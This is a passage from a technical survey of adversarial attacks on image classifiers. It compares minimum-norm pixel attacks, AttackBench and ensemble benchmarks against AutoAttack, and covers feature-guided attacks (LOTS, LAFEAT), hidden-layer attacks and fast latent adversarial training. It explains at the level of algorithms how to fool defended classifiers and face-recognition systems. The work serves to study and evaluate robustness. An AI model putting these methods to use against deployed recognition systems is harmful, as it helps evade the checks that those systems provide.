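| SuperDeepFool | 25 | 0.09 | 37 | 0.09 |

More computation did not bring smaller perturbations in these tests, though it usually does. On ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner used more than 80 times as many gradients as FMN and found perturbations twice as large. SuperDeepFool found the smallest perturbations with fewer than 40 gradients. Its inventors ran these tests, and the attack has not appeared in the large benchmarks discussed below, so its exact rank is uncertain. But the results are evidence against the claim that pixel search inherently requires a lot of computation because an image has 150,528 channel values, since a backward pass computes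 the derivative with respect to all of them at once.

### Moving the limit during the search

FMN, short for fast minimum-norm attack, treats the perturbation limit ε as something to adjust at every step:

1. Run the current image forward and backward through the network, and record its perturbation if the label is wrong and the perturbation is the smallest so far.
2. If the label is wrong, reduce ε to just below the smallest successful size. If it is still correct, increase ε.
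3. Move along the gradient by a set distance, whatever the gradient's own length.
4. Bring the result back within ε of the original image and within the valid pixel range.

The adjustments and the steps shrink over time, so the image crosses back and forth over the boundary, staying closer and closer to it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so 500 steps take 1,000 passes.

APGD, a variant of PGD that sets its own step size, was designed for a fixed limit on perturbation size. To search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds, Cinà and colleagues run it ten times. In the ℓ∞ norm, they start at 1/255 and double the limit after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one failure and one success. They then repeatedly try the midpoint between the highest limit that failed and the lowest that succeeded. With 2,000 passes in total, each run gets about 200.

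*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) replaces the ten runs with a single run of an attack called APGDmin. APGDmin keeps APGD's updates but takes its first limit from the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. After each step, it reduces or increases the limit, as FMN does, and scales the step size in proportion. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far. Each step again takes two passes.

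### AttackBench's common limit and score

Before AttackBench, developers of new attacks usually compared them with older ones under different pass limits and on different models. Cinà and colleagues enforced their limit of 2,000 passes with a wrapper around each model, without changing the attacks' code. The wrapper counted passes and saved the best adversarial example. After the last permitted pass, it returned the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack kept running but could not improve.

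Cinà and colleagues compute the optimality score from the areas under two curves of accuracy against perturbation size, one for the attack itself and one for the smallest perturbations that any attack found. Each area equals an average distance, so the score, as a fraction of 1, can also be written as

score = (a · ε₀ − D) / (a · ε₀ − D*)

Here a is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best attack succeeds on the last remaining image. D is the attack's average distance, counting images misclassified from the start as zero and capping distances at ε₀. D* is the same average for the best distances found by any attack. The score's scale depends on ε₀, which is set by the most resistant image, so a score close to 100% can hide a noticeable difference in perturbation size. If a · ε₀ is four times D*, an attack that scores 99% finds perturbations 3% larger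 than the best on average.

In the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD and DDN, the attack FMN was developed from, both scored 92.9, and FMN scored 90.8. Two DeepFool implementations were among the weakest attacks. One scored 40.6 with about 256 forward and 255 backward passes, and the other scored 32.3 with 269 forward and 1,341 backward passes. These counts are much higher than the 14 gradients that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted on one undefended network, but Cinà and colleagues averaged theirs over five models, four of them defended.

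An attack's implementation affected its score as much as the choice of algorithm did. One software library's version of APGD scored about 26 in the ℓ1 norm, compared with 90.9 for the original code. The library's version started from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller limits. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD with different loss functions scored 97 and 39.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. A new attack can therefore appear to beat pixel search only because its developers compared it with a poor implementation.

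### Adversarial Frontiers

No attack in AttackBench scored 100, because different attacks did best on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore studied how to divide a fixed number of passes among several attacks. They tested 30 classifiers built or trained to resist attack, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. They used 17 of the classifiers to choose the division and the other 13 to test it.

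The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, APGDmin, DDN, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA and σ-zero. Not all of them work in every norm. Each run lasts up to 1,000 passes. Besides an ordinary run, an attack can have separate runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels, and most attacks can also restart from five random points. The "attack frontier" consists of the smallest distance that any of these runs finds for each image. For the ℓ∞ norm, all the runs together would take about 60,000 passes per image.

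A greedy procedure selects a combination of attacks that uses fewer passes. It starts with no passes assigned. At each step, it chooses the attack and the increase in passes that would raise the average optimality score most per added pass, until it reaches the total. Scionis and colleagues saved the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can stop early and resume later. At 4,000 passes in the ℓ∞ norm, FMN receives 800 and APGDmin receives 3,200. APGDmin divides its passes between two loss functions and uses most of them on the one based on differences between class scores. In the ℓ2 norm, FMN receives none.

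AutoAttack, the standard test for defended classifiers, served as the comparison. It runs four attacks at one fixed perturbation limit: two versions of APGD with different losses, the minimum-norm attack FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once any of the four succeeds, so it needs more passes on more robust models. In the ℓ∞ norm, it averaged 192 passes per image on a model that failed on every image and 6,691 on one that withstood the attacks on 67.8% of images.

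AutoAttack reports only whether it succeeded within the limit. To give it an optimality score, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten limits per model and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows average scores on the 13 held-out models. The averages for AutoAttack and for 8,000 passes were calculated from their results for individual models, as were all the averages for ℓ0, which counts the changed pixel values.

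| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 passes | 8,000 passes | 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| ℓ1 | 97.83 | 97.83 | 98.61 | 98.94 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14 | 98.83 | 99.36 | 99.56 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23 | 99.29 | 99.47 | 99.57 |

The gains from extra passes shrink quickly. In the ℓ2 norm, the second 4,000 passes add 0.53 points and the third add 0.20. In the ℓ∞ norm, they add 0.18 and 0.10, and Scionis and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to the amount of earlier work on that norm. The 12,000-pass ensemble equals or beats AutoAttack on all 13 models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞.

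This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because they were built to maximise the score and drawn from the same pool that defines a perfect result. Straight lines between ten points can also lie above AutoAttack's true accuracy curve, which would lower the attack's score. However, the ten runs together used many more passes than a single run of AutoAttack.

At the standard limits for which AutoAttack was designed, the results are more even. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles reduce accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in ℓ2 and 0.6 points more in ℓ1, on average. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack is ahead by 0.2 points and does at least as well on most models, using at most 6,691 passes. AutoAttack remains the better choice if the only question is whether an image withstands a change of 8/255, but the ensembles are better for measuring how small a successful change can be.

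Minimum-norm attacks can also reduce the computation needed for a fixed-limit test. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted version of APGD in AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool. Across six defended CIFAR-10 models, this reduced the average number of gradient computations per image from 721–1,469 to 432–715. Measured accuracy changed little on three models, fell by about four points on two, and rose by 0.8 points on one.

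The choice of limit also affects how models rank. Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack in the ℓ2 norm, and 17 moved by at least five places as the limit changed.

### Every distance is an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.2 that changes the label, the smallest such perturbation has length at most 0.2. It may be much shorter, because the attack can miss shorter ones. More passes can reduce the best distance found but never increase it. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack can miss perturbations that change the label.

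Even the largest ensemble misses some smaller perturbations that AutoAttack finds. On one ImageNet model, 33.1% of images withstood all 12,000 passes at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, but only 32.2% withstood AutoAttack. So for at least nine of the 1,000 images, the ensemble's best perturbation was larger than necessary. On another ImageNet model, the ensemble did better in the ℓ2 norm, where 15.5% of images withstood it and 20.3% withstood AutoAttack.

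The gap between an attack's perturbation and the smallest possible one can be measured only where exact search is feasible. In the ℓ∞ norm, Weng and colleagues compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with Reluplex, an exact method, on two digit classifiers with 20 neurons per layer. The attack's average perturbation was 4% larger than the true minimum for the two-layer network and 19% larger for the three-layer one. For a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, they could only place the minimum between a certified lower bound, which averaged 0.022, and the attack's distance, which averaged 0.148, almost seven times as much. Newer attacks and tighter bounds would narrow that range, but the exact results cover only two tiny networks, which is too little evidence to estimate the error on an ImageNet classifier.

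*E-Globe* (2026) found a related weakness in PGD under a fixed limit on perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, PGD took 0.002 seconds on average to find an adversarial example, but its estimate of the worst possible score margin was often off by more than 0.2. A search based on nonlinear programming kept the error below 0.005. PGD therefore often missed the most damaging perturbation within the limit, but this does not necessarily mean that a smaller perturbation would succeed.

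Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its accuracy curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. Within their test, this early rejection is sensible because more passes could only lower the new defence's curve. But both curves are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve below the new one's, so the comparison does not show which classifier is more robust.

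The bounds may be especially loose for defences that hide or distort gradients, because every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully. AutoAttack partly avoids this problem because it includes Square, which searches by trial and error without gradients, though this kind of search has drawbacks too.

### No feature-space attack in the pool

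All seven attacks in the pool of Scionis and colleagues, and all 20 in AttackBench, change pixels and use the classifier's output scores to guide the changes. None uses a loss on hidden features, alters a hidden layer or searches a generator's codes. A score of 99.57 means that an ensemble comes close to the best result this kind of pixel search has found. It isn't evidence that pixel search beats feature-space search, because neither benchmark compared the two.

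It also doesn't show how much room is left for improvement, because the distance between the frontier and the true minimum is unknown. A feature-guided search might find smaller perturbations on images where output gradients misdirect the pool. Showing a general advantage would require tests on many images, with the same number of passes for each method.

The benchmark could accommodate such a test because it requires only a distance for each image. A feature-objective attack could be included almost unchanged, and a hidden-layer attack could be included if the total also counted the passes used for inversion. A latent-code attack would require a different unit of computation, because counting passes through the target model leaves out the decoder.

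## Making an image imitate another image's internal features

Feature-objective attacks change an image's pixels, using the model's hidden features to guide the changes. The main white-box tests of these attacks date from 2015 to 2021, and the attacks' inventors ran them. The earliest attacks try to copy a given set of features. A later attack, LAFEAT, aims only for a wrong label and uses hidden features as an additional signal.

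### Copying a guide image

Sabour and colleagues alter a source image so that its features at one layer are as close as possible to a guide image's, without changing any pixel channel by more than a limit δ. The search doesn't use class labels. They optimise with L-BFGS-B, a version of L-BFGS that keeps each variable within fixed bounds. In their tests on six networks, it ran for up to 500 iterations, each requiring at least one forward and one backward pass through the layers up to the chosen one.

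Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, with 154,587 input values and 4,096 units in its last hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and set δ to 10 on the 0–255 brightness scale. CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label. On five other networks, including GoogLeNet, the label matched the guide's in 97% to 100% of cases.

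Each entry in the table is the average distance between the image's features and the guide's after the attack, as a fraction of the distance before it.

| Pixel limit δ (out of 255) | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

In the last hidden layer, a change of 10 levels removes 88% of the distance, but going from 15 levels to 25 removes only two more percentage points. The early layer is much harder to match, probably because it still holds most of the detail of the original picture. The number of units does not explain the difference by itself, since a neighbouring layer with less than a quarter as many units gave almost the same ratios as the second convolutional layer.

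Imitating a guide image moves an image's features far from their starting point. At δ = 10, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source in the last hidden layer than the average distance between two images of the source's class. A single linear approximation of the network is not accurate enough over such distances. When Sabour and colleagues repeated the search using the network's linearisation at the source image, the altered images remained at least 80% as far from the guide as the source had been. The attack therefore has to recompute the gradient many times.

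The method also fails on some images and networks. For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. On a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the search often stopped far from the guide when it used the last hidden layer, but worked readily with the class scores. They suggest that retraining had distorted the hidden layer, so Euclidean distance there was no longer a useful loss.

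### Copying features compared with changing a label

Sabour and colleagues compared their images with those from the label attack of Szegedy and colleagues by internal activity, not perturbation size. They took the units active for either the source image or the altered image and measured what share were active for both. In the last hidden layer, the share was 12% for the feature attack and 39% for the label attack. In the third convolutional layer, it was 60% and 85%. Copying a guide image's features thus changes which units are active far more than changing a label does. Part of the gap may reflect larger pixel changes, since the label attack looks for a small perturbation and the feature attack may use the whole perturbation limit.

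In the two-pixel classifier solved earlier, matching another image's features can take a much larger perturbation than changing the label. The image (0.5, 1) has features (5, 1), and the nearest label change is 0.0995 away. Suppose the guide is (0.3, 0.5), which has features (3, 0.5) and belongs to the other class. The feature map is invertible, so only the guide has those features. An exact match therefore requires turning the source into the guide. That change has length 0.539, more than five times what is needed to change the label. Unlike this feature map, deep networks discard information, so an image close to the source can come near the guide's features without looking like the guide.

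An attacker who steers towards the guide but stops as soon as the label changes may lose very little. Let v be the difference between the guide's features and the source's. The feature distance falls fastest when the pixels move along Jᵀv, while the shortest route to the boundary runs along −Jᵀw. If θ is the angle between these two pixel directions, and is less than 90°, the linear approximation gives

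distance to the boundary along Jᵀv = (m / ‖Jᵀw‖) / cos θ

In the example, cos θ is 0.997, so the label changes at a perturbation length of 0.0998 instead of 0.0995. With a badly chosen guide, cos θ could be close to zero, which would make the perturbation very long. Under the linear approximation, the perturbation can never be shorter than that of the best label attack.

### LOTS and early stopping

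LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) stops early in this way. In *Exploring LOTS in Deep Neural Networks*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) first computed a single gradient and searched along it for the smallest change that produced the desired label. On one image of a handwritten 4, they measured how much each layer's features had to weaken before the label changed. For the two convolutional layers, this meant changing the image by more than 100 brightness levels, while for the later layers the image barely changed.

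The iterative version, which Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, describe in detail for a network's class scores, repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of ½‖t − φ(x′)‖² with respect to the pixels, where t is the target feature vector.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry and step against it, so that no channel moves by more than one brightness level.
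3. Round a copy of the image to whole brightness levels and classify it. Stop if it has the desired label, and otherwise continue from the unrounded image.

LOTS sets no limit on pixel changes and keeps the perturbation small only by stopping early. Each step takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so the cap of 500 steps allows about 1,500 passes per image. Rozsa and colleagues present LOTS as an alternative that needs less computation than the L-BFGS search of Sabour and colleagues, but neither group gives running times. The saving is plausible because LOTS usually does much less work, but the amount is unknown.

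Rozsa and colleagues mainly report the size of the change as a perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). PASS aligns the two images, so that slight shifts and rotations do not count, and then compares their local structure. Identical images score 1. PASS can rank perturbations differently from the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. When they turned a 4 into a 9, the later layers gave smaller perturbations than the first layer by both norms, but lower similarity scores.

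They also ran LOTS with label-like targets, so the two goals can be compared using the same optimiser. On VGG Face, a face-recognition network, they aimed 12 photographs at each of more than 2,600 people, using either the ideal output for that person or a typical vector of that person's hidden features as the target. On GoogLeNet, they aimed eight photographs at each of 999 wrong classes. The label-like target was a score of 100 for the desired class and −100 for all others, and the alternative was the average score vector of real images in that class. The table gives averages over the starting photographs.

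| Network | Target | PASS | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | Ideal output | 0.978 | 98.4% |
| VGG Face | Hidden features | 0.983 | 98.3% |
| GoogLeNet | Artificial class scores | 0.995 | 99.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Average class scores | 0.994 | 99.4% |

On VGG Face, targeting hidden features gave slightly less visible changes for 10 of the 12 photographs. The order was reversed on GoogLeNet, but both of its targets are vectors of class scores, so that test provides little evidence about hidden layers. The small differences are consistent with the linear calculation, in which the extra perturbation depends only on the angle between the two directions if the search stops when the label changes. None of these runs used a strong minimum-norm attack such as Carlini–Wagner, which might have found smaller perturbations than those produced with either target.

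Copying features has a clear advantage when the system under attack compares features. Openmax, for example, replaces a network's final layer and compares an image's class scores with each class's average, so that it can reject an image as belonging to no known class. Against GoogLeNet with Openmax, LOTS succeeded about 81% of the time with the artificial scores and 99.5% with the average ones. Some face-recognition systems also compare features, accepting a match when two faces' hidden features are close enough. LOTS impersonated every target on two such systems, with higher similarity scores than on the ordinary classifier.

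The detector in *Deep Latent Defence* (2019) looks at an image's nearest neighbours in a learned feature space. An attacker who knew about the detector made each image imitate the target class by pulling its features towards the centre of that class. This made the attack stronger, but the detector still caught a high proportion of the images.

### LAFEAT's extra outputs

An attacker who only wants a wrong label doesn't need to copy another image's features. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) seek only a wrong label and use hidden layers to improve the search direction. They took several defended networks that had resisted PGD and ran PGD against the features of a single block of layers. Many of the resulting images also fooled the whole network. A defence can make the output loss nearly flat around an image, which leaves PGD without a useful gradient, while the hidden features still respond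 strongly to the pixels.

Before the attack, Yu and colleagues attach a small classifier to each block of layers. Each classifier averages every feature channel over the image and applies one linear layer to produce a score for every class. They train these classifiers on the ordinary training images and leave the original network unchanged. The attack then uses one classifier, usually the one on the second-to-last block.

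Let z_out be the network's class scores and z_hid the extra classifier's, and let m_out and m_hid be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival in each. LAFEAT computes its loss on the mixture

z = β · z_out / m_out + (1 − β) · z_hid / m_hid

Dividing by the leads puts the two sets of scores on the same scale, so neither dominates because its numbers are larger. Once the extra classifier mislabels the image, LAFEAT sets β to 1 and uses only the network's output. The pixel update resembles PGD's, with momentum and a step size that shrinks steadily to zero.

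The best β varies between defences, so LAFEAT tries several. The main version takes 100 steps with each of six values of β to move the prediction away from the correct label, then does the same to move it towards each of the nine wrong labels. This takes at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with 8,300 for AutoAttack.

### Accuracy against AutoAttack

Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 24 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. They used an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. LAFEAT lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 24 networks. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks.

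| Defence | PGD | FAB | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum forward passes | 100 | 100 | 8,300 | 6,000 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.26% | 60.72% | 60.04% | 59.97% |
| TRADES | 55.50% | 53.96% | 53.08% | 52.98% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.13% | 43.34% | 36.45% | 35.24% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 78.68% | 19.14% | 13.42% | 11.16% |
| Manifold regularisation | 77.68% | 27.18% | 1.35% | 0.22% |

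LAFEAT lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack by 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points on 12 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, or 6 to 16 of the 10,000 test images, and by 0.22 to 2.26 points on the other eight. A larger version of LAFEAT, with up to 100,000 forward passes, lowered accuracy by at most another 0.10 points. On the additional images it broke, LAFEAT found a perturbation within the limit where AutoAttack had found none. The test does not measure whether LAFEAT's perturbations are smaller on the remaining images.

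The pass counts for LAFEAT and AutoAttack include only forward passes. LAFEAT also runs a backward pass at every step, while AutoAttack's Square component runs none, so counting both kinds would shrink LAFEAT's saving in computation and might reverse it. The counts also leave out the training of the extra classifiers, though the attacker does this only once per network. Yu and colleagues also compared LAFEAT with AutoAttack's most effective component on four networks, and found that LAFEAT often needed far fewer steps to reach the same success rate.

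### How much the hidden features contribute

LAFEAT differs from PGD in its loss, step sizes, choice of targets and use of hidden features. Yu and colleagues separated these contributions on a network with ordinary adversarial training. PGD with 100 steps reduced accuracy to 47.06%, while LAFEAT reduced it to 41.21% without hidden features and 41.05% with them. Hidden features account for only 0.16 of the roughly six percentage points LAFEAT gained over PGD. That is about as large as LAFEAT's usual margin over AutoAttack on networks of this type, so LAFEAT without hidden features might be roughly level with AutoAttack.

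Across 14 defended networks, by contrast, adding hidden features reduced average accuracy more than any of the other three changes did, regardless of which of those were already in use. For half of the 14, accuracy under LAFEAT was more than 20 points below the originally reported figure. The average therefore gives a lot of weight to networks on which PGD stalls, where an extra signal should help most.

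Even there, an attack can improve on PGD without using hidden features. Against the stylized defence, PGD left 78.68% accuracy, while FAB, which follows only the network's output scores, left 19.14% with the same number of steps. AutoAttack also found most of the remaining weakness without hidden features. PGD failed on such networks mostly because of its particular loss and step rule, and better pixel searches had already fixed much of that problem before LAFEAT added its 2.26 points.

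### Later evaluations

AutoAttack, not LAFEAT, became the usual test for new defences. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) describes AutoAttack at 8/255 as the standard evaluation of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls AutoAttack "undoubtedly the most powerful attack method to date", and *Learn from the Past* (2023) also treats it as the recognised benchmark. These descriptions reflect common practice and are not evidence that AutoAttack beats LAFEAT in a direct comparison.

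AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* left out attacks of this kind, so the evidence for LAFEAT's advantage comes from its inventors' 2021 results. LAFEAT showed this small advantage at the standard ℓ∞ limits, where the newer pixel ensembles do not beat AutoAttack on average. A new test could therefore still show that hidden features help on a few images.

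## Changing a hidden layer directly

LAFEAT uses hidden features but still changes pixels, so each of its steps runs through the whole network. A hidden-layer attack changes the features directly, so each step runs through only the layers above them and takes less computation. An attacker who wants an image then has to find an input that produces those features, and this inversion takes additional steps.

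### Where the saving comes from

Let a full attack step, one forward and one backward pass through the network, take one unit of compute, with a fraction p of it used by the layers below the chosen hidden layer. The attacker runs these lower layers once to obtain the features h(x). Each step then uses only the upper layers, so T hidden-layer steps take about T(1 − p) units.

Inversion uses only the lower layers, because it compares the features of the current image with the target features. Each inversion step costs p, so with S of them the total is

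T(1 − p) + Sp

T pixel steps take T units of compute, which is p(T − S) more than this total. The hidden-layer method therefore takes less compute only if S is below T. The table shows the compute required when the lower layers account for 60% of a step and T is 20.

| Search | Cost in full steps |
|---|---|
| 20 pixel steps | 20 |
| 20 hidden-layer steps, without an image | 8 |
| 20 hidden-layer steps and 10 inversion steps | 14 |
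| 20 hidden-layer steps and 20 inversion steps | 20 |
| 20 hidden-layer steps and 50 inversion steps | 38 |

The share p affects how much computation the attacker saves or adds, but not which route needs less. In a deeper layer, the search steps take less computation and the inversion steps take more. The formula leaves out the first run through the lower layers and a final run to check the image's label, which matter only when S is close to T.

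The comparison also assumes that both searches need the same number of steps. If two hidden-layer steps achieved as much as 20 pixel steps, they would take only as much computation as 0.8 pixel steps, and the hidden-layer attack would still need less computation overall if inversion took fewer than 32 steps. Such a saving is most plausible at the last hidden layer, where a formula gives the shortest step to a flat boundary. Even then, the inversion may find no suitable image. The 2025 attack P2FA also depends on an inversion step.

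*Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2019) replaces the S inversion steps with a single run of a generator, which is trained once to turn a classifier's features back into images. The method pushes an image's features across a linear boundary between two classes and decodes the result. However, the label that the classifier's upper layers give the altered features sometimes differs from the label that the whole classifier gives the decoded image. The generator learns only to reproduce ordinary images from their features, so its training does not ensure that a decoded image keeps the altered features.

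### The hidden layers of robust networks

Adversarial training makes a network more robust by training it on adversarial examples built against its current weights. Kumari and colleagues attacked the hidden layers of networks trained this way with PGD, limiting the perturbations in proportion to how far pixel attacks move the features. On every data set, the networks were less accurate under hidden-layer attacks than under pixel attacks. Accuracy generally fell as the attack moved deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last layers.

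Part of this weakness may be out of reach for anyone who can change only pixels. Suppose an image has one pixel x, the lower layer copies it into two features, z₁ = z₂ = x, and the upper layer computes the score difference

s = 1 − 10(z₁ − z₂)

Every image gives s = 1, so no pixel change can alter the label. An attacker who can change the hidden layer directly can make s negative by raising z₁ and lowering z₂ by slightly more than 0.05 each.

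Kumari and colleagues also estimated each part's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the corresponding change in its input. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of the constants of its two parts. In the one-pixel example, the constants are √2 for the lower part and 10√2 for the upper part, so the bound is 20, but the constant of the whole network is 0. In their experiments, adversarial training lowered the constant of the whole network but had no consistent effect on the constants of the upper parts. A network can therefore be robust even if one of its hidden layers is fragile. In tests on handwritten digits, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that ranking the same defences by accuracy under attack and by the stability of hidden features can give opposite orders.

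Kumari and colleagues' Latent Attack alternates between using PGD to search for a perturbation of a hidden layer and searching for an input image that reproduces the perturbed layer. Both searches take the same number of steps, and the second keeps the pixel change within its limit.

The table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under this attack and under PGD. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3 in the digits and 8/255 in the photographs.

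| Data set | Latent Attack | PGD | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.78% | 92.52% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.46% | 47.41% | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.87% | 23.01% | 10 |

The Latent Attack did better by 1.74 percentage points on the digits, but the two attacks performed almost equally on the photographs. Its lead of 0.14 points on CIFAR-100 is less than extra PGD steps can achieve. On a similar CIFAR-100 network, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by 0.51 points.

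The two searches use equal numbers of steps (S = T), so each round takes as much computation as the same number of PGD steps. The Latent Attack could save computation only by needing fewer steps overall, and comparing accuracy alone cannot show whether it does. It also worked best at early layers, where p is small and skipping the lower layers saves little computation. The attack did not clearly beat PGD, so either small pixel changes cannot exploit most of the weakness in the deeper layers, or the inversion missed the images that would have exploited it.

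### Why training can skip inversion

A developer training a robust network can perturb the hidden features directly, without making an adversarial image, because they control the network. They then compute the loss from the perturbed features and adjust the weights to reduce it. With p = 0.6, ten attack steps per batch take about 4 units of computation instead of 10, and the weight update adds about 1 in either case. The risk is that the network learns to resist feature values that no image produces.

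Latent adversarial training, as Kumari and colleagues introduced it, improves robustness but does not reduce computation. For each batch, they ran PGD on the pixels and then on a hidden layer, and trained on a weighted sum of the two losses. In their best CIFAR-10 setting, the hidden-layer loss received 80% of the weight. After ordinary adversarial training, they fine-tuned the networks with this method for one to five passes through the training data. The table shows accuracy under 100 steps of PGD for this method, for continued ordinary adversarial training, and for adding random noise to the hidden layer.

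| Data set | Ordinary adversarial training | Random hidden noise | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Random noise gave little improvement, so the gains depend on the direction of the change to the hidden layer. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but fell by about two points on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

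PGD probably overstates the accuracy of these networks under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower accuracy than had been reported, often by more than 10%. However, the CIFAR-10 network with latent adversarial training also remained more accurate than the networks it was compared with under several black-box attacks. These attacks do not use the network's own gradients, so distorted gradients are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

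### SLAT's free hidden-layer gradients

Training with FGSM is much cheaper than training with PGD because each batch needs only one attack step. It often suffers from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy under PGD while still resisting FGSM. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, try to prevent this by changing hidden layers as well as pixels. Their method, SLAT (single-step latent adversarial training), treats each batch as follows:

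1. Run the images forward and backward through the network, as FGSM does. On its way to the pixels, the backward pass computes the gradient at every hidden layer. Keep the gradients at two chosen layers.
2. Run the images forward again. Add a perturbation to the pixels, and another to each chosen layer when the computation reaches it.
3. Update the weights to reduce the resulting loss.

The perturbation at layer k is the FGSM step for that layer:

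δₖ = ηₖ · sign(∇L at layer k)

where ηₖ is the step size. To a linear approximation, the perturbations together raise the loss by the sum of ηₖ‖∇L at layer k‖₁ over the chosen layers and the pixels. Reducing the loss therefore also shrinks these gradients. Park and Lee argue that this makes the loss more nearly linear around each image, so that a single gradient step is a better guide to the worst perturbation.

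They trained a Wide ResNet with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel and compared SLAT with several other methods. Free-AT uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and gradient alignment penalizes changes in the input gradient's direction between nearby points. The table shows accuracy against AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-10: accuracy | TinyImageNet: minutes | TinyImageNet: accuracy |
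|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 383.2 | 48.65% | 3,098.3 | 18.78% |
| FGSM with gradient alignment | 297.9 | 46.22% | 2,032.2 | 18.34% |
| Free-AT | 119.4 | 41.02% | 911.6 | 6.06% |
| FGSM | 100.5 | 0.00% | 779.8 | 6.63% |
| SLAT | 104.6 | 44.62% | 785.5 | 16.38% |

SLAT took 4% longer than FGSM on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter as long as PGD on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Its accuracy under attack was lower than PGD's by 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on TinyImageNet. SLAT is faster than PGD because it takes one attack step instead of seven. It runs every layer in both passes, so it doesn't get the reduction in computation described by the T(1 − p) formula. The hidden-layer perturbations keep the network from collapsing as it does under plain FGSM.

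The choice of layers strongly affects accuracy. Park and Lee perturbed two early groups of layers. When they perturbed two later groups instead, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0%. Perturbing all four groups gave 43.58%, and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 85.91% to 81.41%. They used a step size of 8/255 at every layer, despite the layers' different scales, and found that it worked well enough without tuning.

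Later evidence does not settle whether SLAT beats newer methods that perturb only pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) compares SLAT with other methods but reuses Park and Lee's numbers. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes SLAT but does not test it. The paper's single-step method, ATAS, takes smaller steps on images with larger gradients. It reached 48.72% accuracy under AutoAttack with the same type of network and pixel limit, and took about as long as FGSM with a random start.

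That is 4.1 points above SLAT's published result, but differences in training settings can change a score by more than that. FGSM with gradient alignment scored 46.22% in Park and Lee's tests and 39.44% in Huang and colleagues' tests. Not all newer methods score higher than SLAT. An FGSM variant in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reached 42.43% with the same type of network and limit.

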